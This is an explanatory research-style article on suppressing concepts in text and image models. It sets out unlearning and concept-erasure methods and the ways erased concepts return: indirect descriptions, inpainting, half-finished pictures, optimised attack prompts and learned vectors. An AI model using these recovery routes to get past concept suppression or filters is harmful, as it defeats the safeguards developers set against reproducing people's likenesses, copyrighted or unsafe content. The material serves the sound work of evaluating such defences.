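# Suppressed concepts that return when described but not named, in text and image models

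## What it means to suppress a concept and to ask for it indirectly

Developers of AI models often want to stop a model from producing a target concept, such as a real person's face, a painter's style, a copyrighted cartoon character, the text of a novel, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Suppression is any measure meant to do this, whether or not it removes the model's knowledge of the concept. Some of the pressure to suppress concepts is legal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of methods for language models, cites the New York Times's lawsuit over the use of its articles in training and the European right to erasure, which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data.

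Suppressing a concept often stops a model from producing it when a prompt names it, but not when a prompt describes it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for image generators, gives a harmless example in which a developer has altered an image model so that it no longer draws dogs. If the alteration worked, the prompt "an image of a dog" produces no dog. But the model still draws one when the prompt describes a loyal, lively companion with a wagging tail that is keen on games and walks.

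A direct prompt names the target concept, while an indirect prompt describes it or gives its context without naming it. Judging the response to either also requires the base model, which is the model before suppression. Wei and colleagues ask whether the usual tests measure a concept's removal from the model or only its disappearance from the surface. The dog example suggests that the concept disappeared only from the surface, but the strength of that evidence depends on how these models work and what the developer changed.

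### How the models turn a prompt into text or a picture

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model then runs those lists through many layers of calculations, which depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The layers mix information between tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The final result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting them slightly at each position so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The trained model has no entry for "dog" that someone could look up and delete. *Machine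 Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that deleting information from a model is nothing like deleting a row from a database.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from a grid of random noise. One network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each word, and each vector also reflects the words around it. A second network estimates how much of the grid is noise. In a process called denoising, the program subtracts part of that estimate and repeats the step, often a few dozen times, until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion, the open model that Wei and colleagues tested, the grid is a compressed form of the picture, and a last network expands it to full size. The prompt steers every step through cross-attention layers, in which each patch of the unfinished picture takes in information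 from the word vectors that match it best. *VisualErase* (2026) describes these layers as the ones that bind text to visual features. The second network learned all this from captioned pictures, by estimating the noise that developers had mixed into them. The link from the word "dog" to a dog's appearance is therefore separate from the ability to draw that appearance, and a developer can damage the link while leaving the ability intact.

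### Four places where suppression can act

Developers can suppress a concept at any stage between the raw training data and the output a user sees. Filters operate closest to the user. These separate programs check the request or the finished output, and are meant to block forbidden material without changing the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes several used in sequence. A language model judges each request before it reaches the image generator. A monitor that handles both text and images then checks everything that goes in, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the larger of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and a forbidden picture got through for 1.09%. On sexual content, the safeguards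 blocked 89.1%. These figures measure the whole system, so we can learn little from them about what the generator would draw on its own. A filter may even need to learn the concept it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that software that screens out Spider-Man has probably had to learn what Spider-Man looks like.

Refusal training changes the model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge in place. The developer trains a chat model on examples in which the right response to certain requests is to decline. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* announced a variation with GPT-5 in August 2025, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer within safety limits instead of teaching it to refuse. Users can hardly tell the effects of this training from those of the filters, but testers with special access can. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares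 versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. Every version with the full set refused a group of biological requests that a safe model should turn down. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused them, and OpenAI then supplied an update that refused them all. A user of the full product would have seen refusals throughout, with no way of knowing that the early model itself contributed almost none of them.

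Changing the weights after training is more ambitious. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or facts. The name for the equivalent in image models is concept erasure: changing the weights so that the model no longer draws a target concept. Ren and colleagues put the aim of unlearning in mathematical form. Let p* be the output probabilities of a retrained model, one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and let p_u be those of the model after unlearning. The task is to find

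p_u = arg min D(p, p*),

that is, to choose, from all the output distributions p that the method can reach, the one closest to p*, where D is some measure of the distance between distributions. This demands two things at once. The model should give away as little as possible about the forgotten data, and it should answer everything else as well as before. The retrained model is the usual standard for success, although Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, are among those who dispute it.

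The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses training by lowering the probability of text that training had made more likely. Pushed too far, this ruins the model for other purposes. Developers therefore minimise a combined loss, L = L_f + λL_r, in which L_f rewards forgetting, L_r penalises damage to what the model should keep, and λ balances the two. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only control the output, and they reserve the word "suppression" for the latter. But they also discuss findings that many removal methods may work like output control in practice, which is a good reason to use the word for both until the evidence is clearer.

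Several erasure methods for image models rewrite cross-attention weights so that the target's name leads to an unrelated concept. If the target is "dog", a prompt that describes a dog without naming it could still produce one, because the edit changes where the word "dog" leads and the description uses other words. *VisualErase* notes that later methods edit more of the associated wording, or train against prompts built to defeat the erasure, so this gap is narrower than it was.

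Leaving data about a concept out of training is meant to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied this to hazardous knowledge in a model of 6.9 billion weights, then tested whether up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens could restore that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites filtering as ten times more robust, in a model of that size, than the best safeguards added after training. The unwanted data is hard to find, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) names accurate labelling at scale as the critical difficulty. Unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good material too. Filtering an existing model's data also means training it again from the start, which few developers will pay to do for one deletion request.

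These last two approaches have begun to overlap. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, in the same training run, mixed in rounds of gradient ascent on medical text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting unseen medical papers, a billion-weight model trained this way then needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

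### Why a suppressed concept can come back

If an indirect prompt produces the target concept, the model may have recalled it because the knowledge was still in the weights and suppression had blocked only some ways of retrieving it. The model may instead have inferred the concept from other knowledge, or the prompt itself may have supplied it.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use a toy example to show how a removed concept can return without the model recalling it. A model has six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer removes "tiger" perfectly but keeps "big" and "striped", because the zebra depends on them. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason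 about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. They argue that it works even on a model that was never trained on the word, and that no unlearning method can do better than such a model, so developers will still need filters.

The case is different when the model works out an answer that the user never stated. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. A user enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model correctly guesses their state of health. It infers this from the prompt and its general knowledge, since its weights contain no record of that person. The harm to the person may be the same as if the model had stored their record, but a better unlearning method would not have prevented it.

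The model probably drew the dog mostly from recall. The phrase about loyalty and a wagging tail does not specify a muzzle, a coat or a way of standing, and the model had learned to draw dogs before anyone altered it. Some of the picture could still be a reconstruction from wolves and foxes, and we cannot rule that out from the picture alone. Recall and reconstruction are also harder to separate in a neural network than in theory, because much of what such a model has learned is generalisation.

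A retrained model helps to separate these explanations if the concept really was absent from its training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a case where it was not. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed, copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for him by name. Its training set included people's own photographs of the character, from Disney World for example, so this also looks like recall, from material that a rule about licences could not exclude.

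### The surviving share

The surviving share is how often the target concept appears after suppression, divided by how often the base model produced it from the same prompts. The division corrects for the possibility that the base model was already bad at following the descriptions.

In an invented example, a developer erases a teapot and an actor from an image model. A tester generates 100 pictures of each before and after the erasure, using descriptions that don't name them.

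| Target concept | Base model | After suppression | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 80 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 30% |
| Actor | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 80% |

The surviving shares show that suppression removed most of the teapots that the description used to produce, but made almost no difference to the actor, whom the base model seldom produced from a description anyway. The raw counts, 4% for the actor and 24% for the teapot, give the opposite impression. Real tests have the same problem. In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to produce the right celebrity in 92.5% of pictures from long descriptions, which would look like very good erasure on a raw count.

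When the base rate is low, the share depends mostly on chance. One more picture of the actor would move it from 80% to 100%, so that 80% is unreliable, and the prompts were too weak to test anything. If the base model never produced the concept, the share is undefined. A high share shows that the concept still appears, but not whether the model recalled it or the prompt revealed it.

Three lines of research supply most of the evidence on these questions. Work on jailbreaks looks for prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Work on unlearning often adds a relearning test, which briefly retrains a suppressed model to see whether it recovers knowledge that the retraining did not supply. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) does not meet that condition, because it restored erased concepts to image models using a few pictures of the erased content. *Understanding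 the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also objects that retraining in effect makes a new model, whereas changing the prompt tests the suppressed model itself. Work on probing leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity.

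## Stable Diffusion: erased concepts described instead of named

Many tests of concept erasure use Stable Diffusion, because its weights are public and anyone can edit them. Three well-known methods are ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), UCE (Unified Concept Editing) and MACE (Mass Concept Erasure). Developers normally start each one by entering the target's name, which affects what the edited model generates when a user describes the target instead.

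### How ESD, UCE and MACE work

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which trains a model to steer away from a concept when its name is in the prompt. The method needs two copies of the model: a frozen one with weights θ*, and one with weights θ that training will alter. At each training step, the second copy produces a half-finished picture x_t from the concept's name c. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name as its prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the name's own contribution, which pulls the picture towards a dog if the name is "dog". Training adjusts the second copy so that its estimate for the name moves towards this target:

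ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

Here ε is the noise estimate, t is the denoising step and η sets the strength of the erasure. Image generation normally adds a multiple of the bracketed difference to move the picture towards what the prompt describes. ESD's target subtracts it, so after 1,000 training steps the word "dog" pushes the picture away from dogs. The developer doesn't need photographs because the model generates its own training pictures.

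Gandikota and colleagues derive this target from a broader aim, which is to make a picture x less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c|x)^η

That aim covers every picture of a dog, whatever the prompt, but the training uses only the name. The effect on other prompts therefore depends on which weights the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention weights and mostly affects prompts that contain the name. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. For nudity and objects, they recommend ESD-u, which changes the other weights. Those weights help draw a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

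UCE involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention weights directly, in less than a minute. Each cross-attention layer has one matrix that turns word vectors into "keys", which determine the parts of the picture that a word affects. Another matrix turns them into "values", which determine what the word adds there. For each matrix, UCE finds the W that minimises

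Σ_{c_i∈E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{c_j∈P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

W_old is the original matrix, E is the set of concepts to erase and P is the set to preserve. Each c_i is the vector for an erased name, and v_i* is what the original matrix gives for a replacement, such as "art" for a particular artist. The first sum is small when the erased names produce their replacements' outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same outputs as before. The problem has an exact solution:

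W = (Σ v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

We can use this to work out what the edit does to other words. Let M be the second bracket before inversion. If the developer erases a single name c and replaces its output with v*, the output for any other vector d changes by

(W − W_old)d = (cᵀM⁻¹d)(v* − W_old c)

The factor cᵀM⁻¹d measures how much d overlaps with the name's vector, adjusted for the preserved concepts. A synonym with a very similar vector gets most of the edit, while words like "loyal" and "wagging" may get hardly any.

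Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *MACE* that a name also leaves traces in the rest of the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. They replaced the vector for "puppy" in an encoded prompt with the vector for the prompt's end marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts by applying a calculation similar to UCE's to the words around the name. If the target is "airplane", the other words in the prompt now give the outputs they would have given if the prompt had said "sky".

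MACE then trains a small add-on to the cross-attention weights for each target. Stable Diffusion generates eight pictures of the target, other software marks where the target appears in them, and training reduces the name's influence on those regions. The training concentrates on later denoising steps, because the early ones produce only a rough outline that could become many people. This focus is meant to keep the erasure of one person, such as the actor Paul Walker, from damaging pictures of another, such as Paul Wesley. A final calculation merges the add-ons for up to 100 concepts.

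Lu and colleagues want the edited model to block synonyms as well, but MACE doesn't require them as input; it takes a model and a list of target phrases. ESD and UCE would also accept descriptions, but users normally enter a name. UCE and MACE both edit cross-attention, but UCE can be used with more kinds of models. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE suits any model with linear cross-attention projections, whereas MACE can't be applied to autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece.

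### The EMMA results

Wei and colleagues presented EMMA at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. It covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content, such as violence. They tested ESD, UCE, MACE and CA on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and FMN on version 2.1. CA and FMN rely on repeated fine-tuning. They prompted for each concept by name, by a variant such as "kitten" for "cat", by a one-sentence description and by a longer description. ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. They generated 30 pictures from each prompt and used image classifiers to check whether the concept appeared in them.

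A description is a fair test only if it identifies the target concept. Wei and colleagues showed 94 of the descriptions to four native English speakers, who picked the concept from five options, two of them visually similar to the right one. They were right for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They were always right about objects. The lowest scores were 79% and 80%, for short descriptions of unsafe content and for art styles.

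Wei and colleagues report the percentage of pictures without the target. The table shows that percentage for two of the five domains and, in brackets, the percentage with the target, which is 100 minus the reported figure.

| | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objects** | | | | |
| Base model | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% (11%) | 17.9% (30%) | 32.4% (46%) | 38.3% (50%) |
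| UCE | 17.4% (18%) | 19.9% (34%) | 22.0% (31%) | 26.2% (34%) |
| MACE | 1.4% (1.5%) | 9.5% (16%) | 23.6% (33%) | 29.5% (38%) |
| **Unsafe content** | | | | |
| Base model | 52.9% | 43.3% | 24.7% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 19.5% (37%) | 19.5% (45%) | 17.0% (69%) | 29.3% (74%) |
| UCE | 37.6% (71%) | 41.8% (97%) | 21.8% (88%) | 33.3% (85%) |
| MACE | 18.6% (35%) | 31.7% (73%) | 20.9% (85%) | 34.5% (88%) |

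MACE erases objects almost completely when the prompt names them. The target appears in only 1.4% of its pictures, compared with 94.3% for the base model, a ratio of about 1.5%. With long descriptions, the rates are 29.5% and 76.8%, and the ratio rises to 38%. For ESD, the ratio rises from 11% to 50%. A developer who tested only names would find MACE much better than UCE, but UCE does slightly better on descriptions.

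UCE's choice of replacement probably explains part of its weakness on names. In this test, UCE replaced "cat" with "animal", and some of the animals a model draws will be cats. MACE replaced "cat" with "sky", and Wei and colleagues also credit its result on names to this specific, unrelated replacement. Such a replacement doesn't help when a prompt describes a cat without naming it.

All three methods do badly at removing unsafe content even when the prompt names it, and 88% of it remains after MACE when the prompt is a long description. Some of this may be due to the classifiers. One of them, Q16, is conservative, according to the paper that introduced ESD, so it may flag harmless pictures. False alarms that are equally common before and after erasure push the surviving share towards 100%. The effect is probably modest. If 10 in every 100 pictures were false alarms in both models, MACE's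 share would be 83%. The prompt for ChatGPT also required the descriptions to be indirect and "fully safe", so the results concern mild hints of unsafe content more than explicit requests for it.

CA and FMN hardly erased the objects, so their results give little evidence about whether describing an erased object brings it back. After CA, 83.5% of images from prompts naming the target still showed it. FMN did no better than the unaltered model.

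### Why the celebrity scores say little

The base model rarely drew the right celebrity from a description, so a low success rate after erasure is weak evidence that the erasure worked. With long descriptions, MACE cut the proportion of correct pictures from 7.5% to 2.4%. This left 32% of the original rate, not far below the figure for objects. The test covered 50 people, with five long descriptions each and 30 pictures per description. That makes 7,500 pictures, so chance isn't the main problem, but the average can't be used to tell whether the few successes came from many of the celebrities or only a handful.

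The descriptions explain much of the base model's failure. ChatGPT wrote them under instructions to use distinctive traits, career highlights and cultural impact. People given such clues picked the right name from a list of five 93% of the time. Stable Diffusion has no list to pick from, and a summary of someone's career contains little about their face. Art styles have a milder version of the same problem. After MACE, the surviving share is 5% by name and 63% by long description, but the base rate for long descriptions is only 10.9%.

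Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, dealt with this by choosing prompts that worked on the original model. They tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts. For most concepts, GPT-4o wrote prompts that didn't mention the target, and they chose from those that made unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw it. An indirect prompt scores zero if the target still appears after erasure. Otherwise, its score is the similarity between the pictures before and after erasure, up to 1. Celebrities scored between 0.48 and 0.75 on average, depending on the method. Most methods resisted the indirect prompts fairly well, though some failed for Donald Trump. This is better evidence than EMMA's that a celebrity's erasure can withstand a description, but it covers only four people, with five pictures per prompt.

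Styles did much worse. ESD scored 0.18, MACE 0.29 and UCE 0.33. We can't turn these into surviving shares, since a low score could mean that the style came back or that the picture changed in other ways. Fuchi and Takagi also erased "Van Gogh style" with another method, SPM, and asked for a painting of a starry night. The result was recognisably in van Gogh's style. They attribute this to how often the phrase and the style occur together. This is a weak example of a description, though, because *The Starry Night* is the title of his most famous painting, so the phrase is almost a second name that a developer could also find and erase.

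### How far to trust the classifiers

All these percentages depend on software that recognises the target, and erasure makes the target harder to recognise. Wei and colleagues checked their object classifier on bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants. For each concept and erasure method, they listed by hand every object in 50 pictures. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that the person and the classifier shared by the total number of different labels they used. Average agreement was 0.97 for the base model's pictures and 0.68 for the edited models' pictures. The other two classifiers they tried did worse on the edited models' pictures.

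If a picture contains a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the classifier also reports a suitcase, the score is 0.75 even though the classifier was right about the backpack. The scores therefore don't show that 32% of the verdicts in EMMA are mistaken. The comparison is also uneven, because the base model's pictures came only from prompts that named the concept, while the edited models' pictures also came from descriptions, which probably produce busier scenes.

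Still, the classifier's errors could distort the surviving share. MACE tends to draw something unrelated when a prompt names the target, and a classifier is unlikely to mistake a sky for a cat. A description may produce a similar animal, which is easier to mistake for a cat. If a third of the objects the classifier found in pictures generated from long descriptions after MACE were false alarms, the surviving share would fall from 38% to 26%, which is still about 17 times the share for names. Correcting for missed objects would raise the share.

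### Categories and their members

Erasing a category tests the same weakness without descriptions. If a developer erases "vehicle", the model should presumably stop drawing cars and buses. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this called SEE, with 79 objects in 11 categories. They combined the objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, and generated four pictures per prompt. They tested six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE.

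After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle 91.6% of the time with MACE, 94.0% with ESD and 94.2% with UCE. The unaltered model's rate was 95.7%, so the edited models kept between 96% and 98% of it. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. The best result was MACE's on kitchen items, where 62% of the unaltered model's rate remained. A prompt for a car names the car and leaves only the category unnamed, but the result fits the idea that these edits attach to the word the developer entered. Some developers might not want "vehicle" to cover cars, in which case this isn't a failure.

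SEE also found failures when the prompt included the erased name. Saha and colleagues erased single objects and then asked for them with added attributes, such as "red bird" after erasing "bird". Averaged over each target and its variants, the object still appeared in 28.7% of pictures after erasure with MACE, compared with 92.7% for the unaltered model. EMMA has a similar test that attaches a prefix to the name, as in "cutecat", and there the object appeared in only 2.2% of pictures after erasure with MACE. The prompts and classifiers differ too much to say which figure is more typical. SEE's figure is likely higher in part because the text encoder gives "bird" a different vector when "small", "red" and "wooden" come before it, so an edit fitted to the plain name may not fully apply.

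### Erasing more without losing similar concepts

An obvious remedy is to erase the descriptions too. Gandikota and colleagues tried something close to this in the 2023 paper that introduced ESD. They used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then generated 100 pictures from prompts that named the tower. The original model drew it in 79 of them, and the edited models in 38 on average. This partly supports their conclusion that ESD responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words, but 48% of the towers remained. They also ran the reverse test, which is more relevant here, erasing the name and prompting with the paraphrases. They reported similar results but gave no figures. ESD's result for long descriptions in EMMA is similar, at 50%, but Wei and colleagues present it as a weakness.

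Wider erasure can damage concepts that resemble the target. In Wei and colleagues' tests on objects, the base model drew similar concepts correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% after UCE, 79.4% after MACE and 74.6% after ESD. The edited models had trouble drawing a motorbike after "bicycle" was erased, for instance. Erasure affected unrelated objects less, and the model still drew them correctly 91.6% of the time after MACE. Saha and colleagues measured greater harm. Accuracy on the concepts that should have stayed fell from 92.2% to 66.9% with UCE and 55.5% with MACE, and it fell most for the concepts closest to the target. With every method they tested, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

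Some later methods have improved on this trade-off. Receler, a 2024 method that trains small add-ons to the model, scored highest on indirect prompts about objects in Fuchi and Takagi's comparison, with 0.66 against 0.58 for UCE, 0.47 for MACE and 0.30 for ESD. It also caused little damage to unrelated concepts. It scored only 0.42 on styles, and the one method that did better on styles, SDD, badly damaged the rest of the model.

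TICoE is a more direct attempt to erase a range of wordings. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, have GPT-5 write a set of phrases for the target. At each training step they blend the phrases' vectors e_i into one:

e_c = Σ w_i e_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

The weights w_i are random, so over many steps the training covers the region between the phrases as well as the phrases themselves. The method uses essentially ESD's training target, with the blend e_c in place of the concept's name. It also feeds in pictures of the concept at several scales, to help separate it from things that only look like it.

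Li and colleagues erased "gun" from the model, then tested it with prompts that an attack had optimised to bring guns back. They also checked whether it could still draw cameras, which are shaped somewhat like guns. The unaltered model drew cameras correctly 92.5% of the time. To test whether the phrases alone explained the gains, they gave the same phrases to the older methods.

| Method | Optimised prompts that still produced a gun | Cameras drawn correctly |
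|---|---|---|
| ESD, standard | 20% | 68% |
| ESD, with the phrases | 20% | 60% |
| UCE, standard | 36% | 87% |
| UCE, with the phrases | 20% | 40% |
| Co-Erasing, standard | 10% | 40% |
| TICoE | 2% | 92% |

The phrases made UCE better at erasing guns, but it then drew fewer than half of the cameras correctly. They did not help ESD resist this attack, and it drew fewer cameras correctly. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also trains on pictures, erased guns well but damaged cameras as much as UCE with the phrases did. TICoE nearly eliminated the guns and kept almost all the cameras, but it took 52 minutes of computing, compared with two for UCE. Both of its additions helped. Without the blended phrases, 38% of the optimised prompts succeeded, and without the multi-scale pictures, 16% did.

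These gains may not carry over to descriptions like EMMA's. The phrases Li and colleagues quote for "church" include "gothic church" and "church tower", which contain the name. Their ordinary test prompts for churches also use the word, and many of their gun prompts name a type of gun. The optimised prompts are a hard test, but they differ from plain descriptions that avoid the name.

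## Stable Diffusion: erased concepts completed from part of an image

An image model can work from part of an existing picture as well as from words, as it does when a user asks it to repair a damaged photograph. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used partial pictures, added noise and other tests to look for concepts that seven methods had supposedly erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. (The first author is Kevin Lu; Shilin Lu was the first author of the MACE paper.) Two of the other authors, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, helped develop ESD and UCE.

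### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Lu and colleagues propose two models of what an erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the way a prompt steers the picture, so the name no longer leads to the target, although the model could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, prompts steer as before, but the edit makes pictures of the target unlikely whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule helps to separate the two:

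P(x|c) ∝ P(x) P(c|x)

If x is a picture of a church and c is the word "church", P(x) is the probability of that picture without any prompt, and P(c|x) measures how strongly the model connects the picture with the word. Avoidance mainly lowers P(c|x), while removal lowers P(x). Both make a church less likely when the prompt contains "church", so a test that uses only the name doesn't show which one occurred.

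If the model has only learned to avoid churches when given the word "church", it should still draw one when prompted in another way. If the concept has been removed, no prompt should produce a church, though the model may also get worse at drawing similar things. The two cases should also differ in what the model draws instead when given the word. After removal, the word still directs the model towards churches, which it can't draw, so it should keep producing the same close alternative. After avoidance, the word no longer directs the model towards churches, so the substitutes should vary.

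ESD aims at removal but trains only on the target's name, so avoidance is the likelier result.

### Seven methods and 13 concepts

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects (church, airliner, garbage truck, chainsaw, parachute, golf ball, French horn, cassette player, tench and English springer spaniel) and the styles of van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. They tested UCE, both versions of ESD and four other methods. Gradient ascent trains the model so that pictures of the target concept become less likely. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeats a calculation like UCE's, each time removing a vector that still brings the concept back. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

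The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target, averaged over the 13 concepts. The learned vector comes from Textual Inversion, which adjusts the vector of a new word until the erased model reproduces pictures of the target. The optimised prompt comes from UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for wording with the same effect. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts, which should stay high.

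| | Name | Learned vector | Optimised prompt | Half-finished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
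| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the concept. In the other tests, UCE and ESD came close to only avoiding the concept, while gradient ascent and STEREO came closer to removing it. The latter two also damaged unrelated concepts the most, so part of their resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

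### Filling a gap in a picture

For the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues masked the center of a picture of the target and had the erased model fill the gap. A classifier then judged the whole picture, and CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, compared the filled region with the target's name. The table also gives the CLIP score for pictures generated from the name alone. After erasure, these pictures hardly ever showed the target, so their scores indicate roughly what each model gets when it fails to produce the target.

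| | Target recognised in whole inpainted picture | CLIP, filled region | CLIP, name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.7% | 29.5 | 30.2 |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 21.1 |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 20.9 |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Task Vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 19.6 |

The first column probably overstates how much of the concept survives, because the classifier is also given the part of the picture that the mask left visible. A church with a badly filled hole in the middle still looks like a church. This would explain why the score is at least 79% for every method, even gradient ascent, after which the model almost never generated the target in any other test.

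The score for the filled region avoids this error, but it separates the methods less clearly. With gradient ascent, the region scores only 0.5 points above the model's failures, so it probably contains little of the target. With UCE, ESD-x and RECE, it scores 4.5 to 5.7 points above them. ESD-u and STEREO have nearly equal gains, 3.0 and 3.1 points, although the other tests put them in opposite groups. The comparison is rough, since CLIP may rate a small region differently from a whole picture.

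Task Vector resisted optimised inputs but failed when given visual context. The learned vector brought the target back in only 6.2% of pictures and the optimised prompt in 10.3%, yet the model inpainted recognisable versions of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Even this result could overstate what the model has retained, because the visible part of the painting contains van Gogh's colours and brushwork, which a model could continue without having learned his style. Reproducing a specific detail hidden by the mask, such as the church spire in the village, would be better evidence of recall.

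### Finishing a half-finished picture

To make the half-finished pictures in the first table, Lu and colleagues ran the base model for five of the 50 denoising steps. They then gave the pictures, which were still mostly noise, to the erased models to complete. UCE's model produced the target 42.7% of the time, which is 55% of the base model's rate of 78.0%. The ratio was 48% for ESD-x, 42% for ESD-u, 4% for STEREO and 1% for gradient ascent.

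The contrast between prompts and pictures is sharpest for RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised prompts revived the concepts RECE had erased 7.2% of the time, while half-finished pictures revived them 36.5% of the time, about five times as often. A developer who had relied on UnlearnDiffAtk would have thought RECE much safer than ESD-u, although RECE did slightly worse than ESD-u when the models were given half-finished pictures.

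The preprint by Lu and colleagues also reports results with the base model running for ten steps. UCE's rate rises to 62.1% and gradient ascent's only to 3.2%, but STEREO's goes from 3.2% to 21.2%. This could mean that STEREO left much of the concept in place and blocks it mainly at the start of the process, or that the base model had already produced most of the image. The result for five steps is better evidence because the base model contributed less.

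No score for the finished picture can fully solve this problem, because the erased model receives information from a model that knows the concept. We would need to give the same half-finished pictures to a model trained from scratch without the target concept. If that model finished 10% of them as churches, because it had learned about towers and pointed windows from other buildings, then about 10 of UCE's 42.7 percentage points could be explained without any memory of churches. If it finished 40% of them as churches, we would learn almost nothing about UCE from the test.

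Lu and colleagues have no such comparison, and training a new Stable Diffusion for each of 13 concepts would be expensive. Gradient ascent is a rough substitute. Its low rates show that the half-finished pictures don't make every model draw the target. But gradient ascent also damaged the model, which got only 52.2% of unrelated concepts right, and an undamaged model that had never seen a church might complete one better. UCE and ESD probably retain much of what they were meant to erase, though the surviving shares of 42% to 55% may include some reconstruction from the partial image.

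### Adding noise

The noise test avoids giving the model any part of the target. The prompt is still the name, and the program adds random noise after each denoising step:

x̃_{t−1} = (x̃_t − αε_D) + ηε

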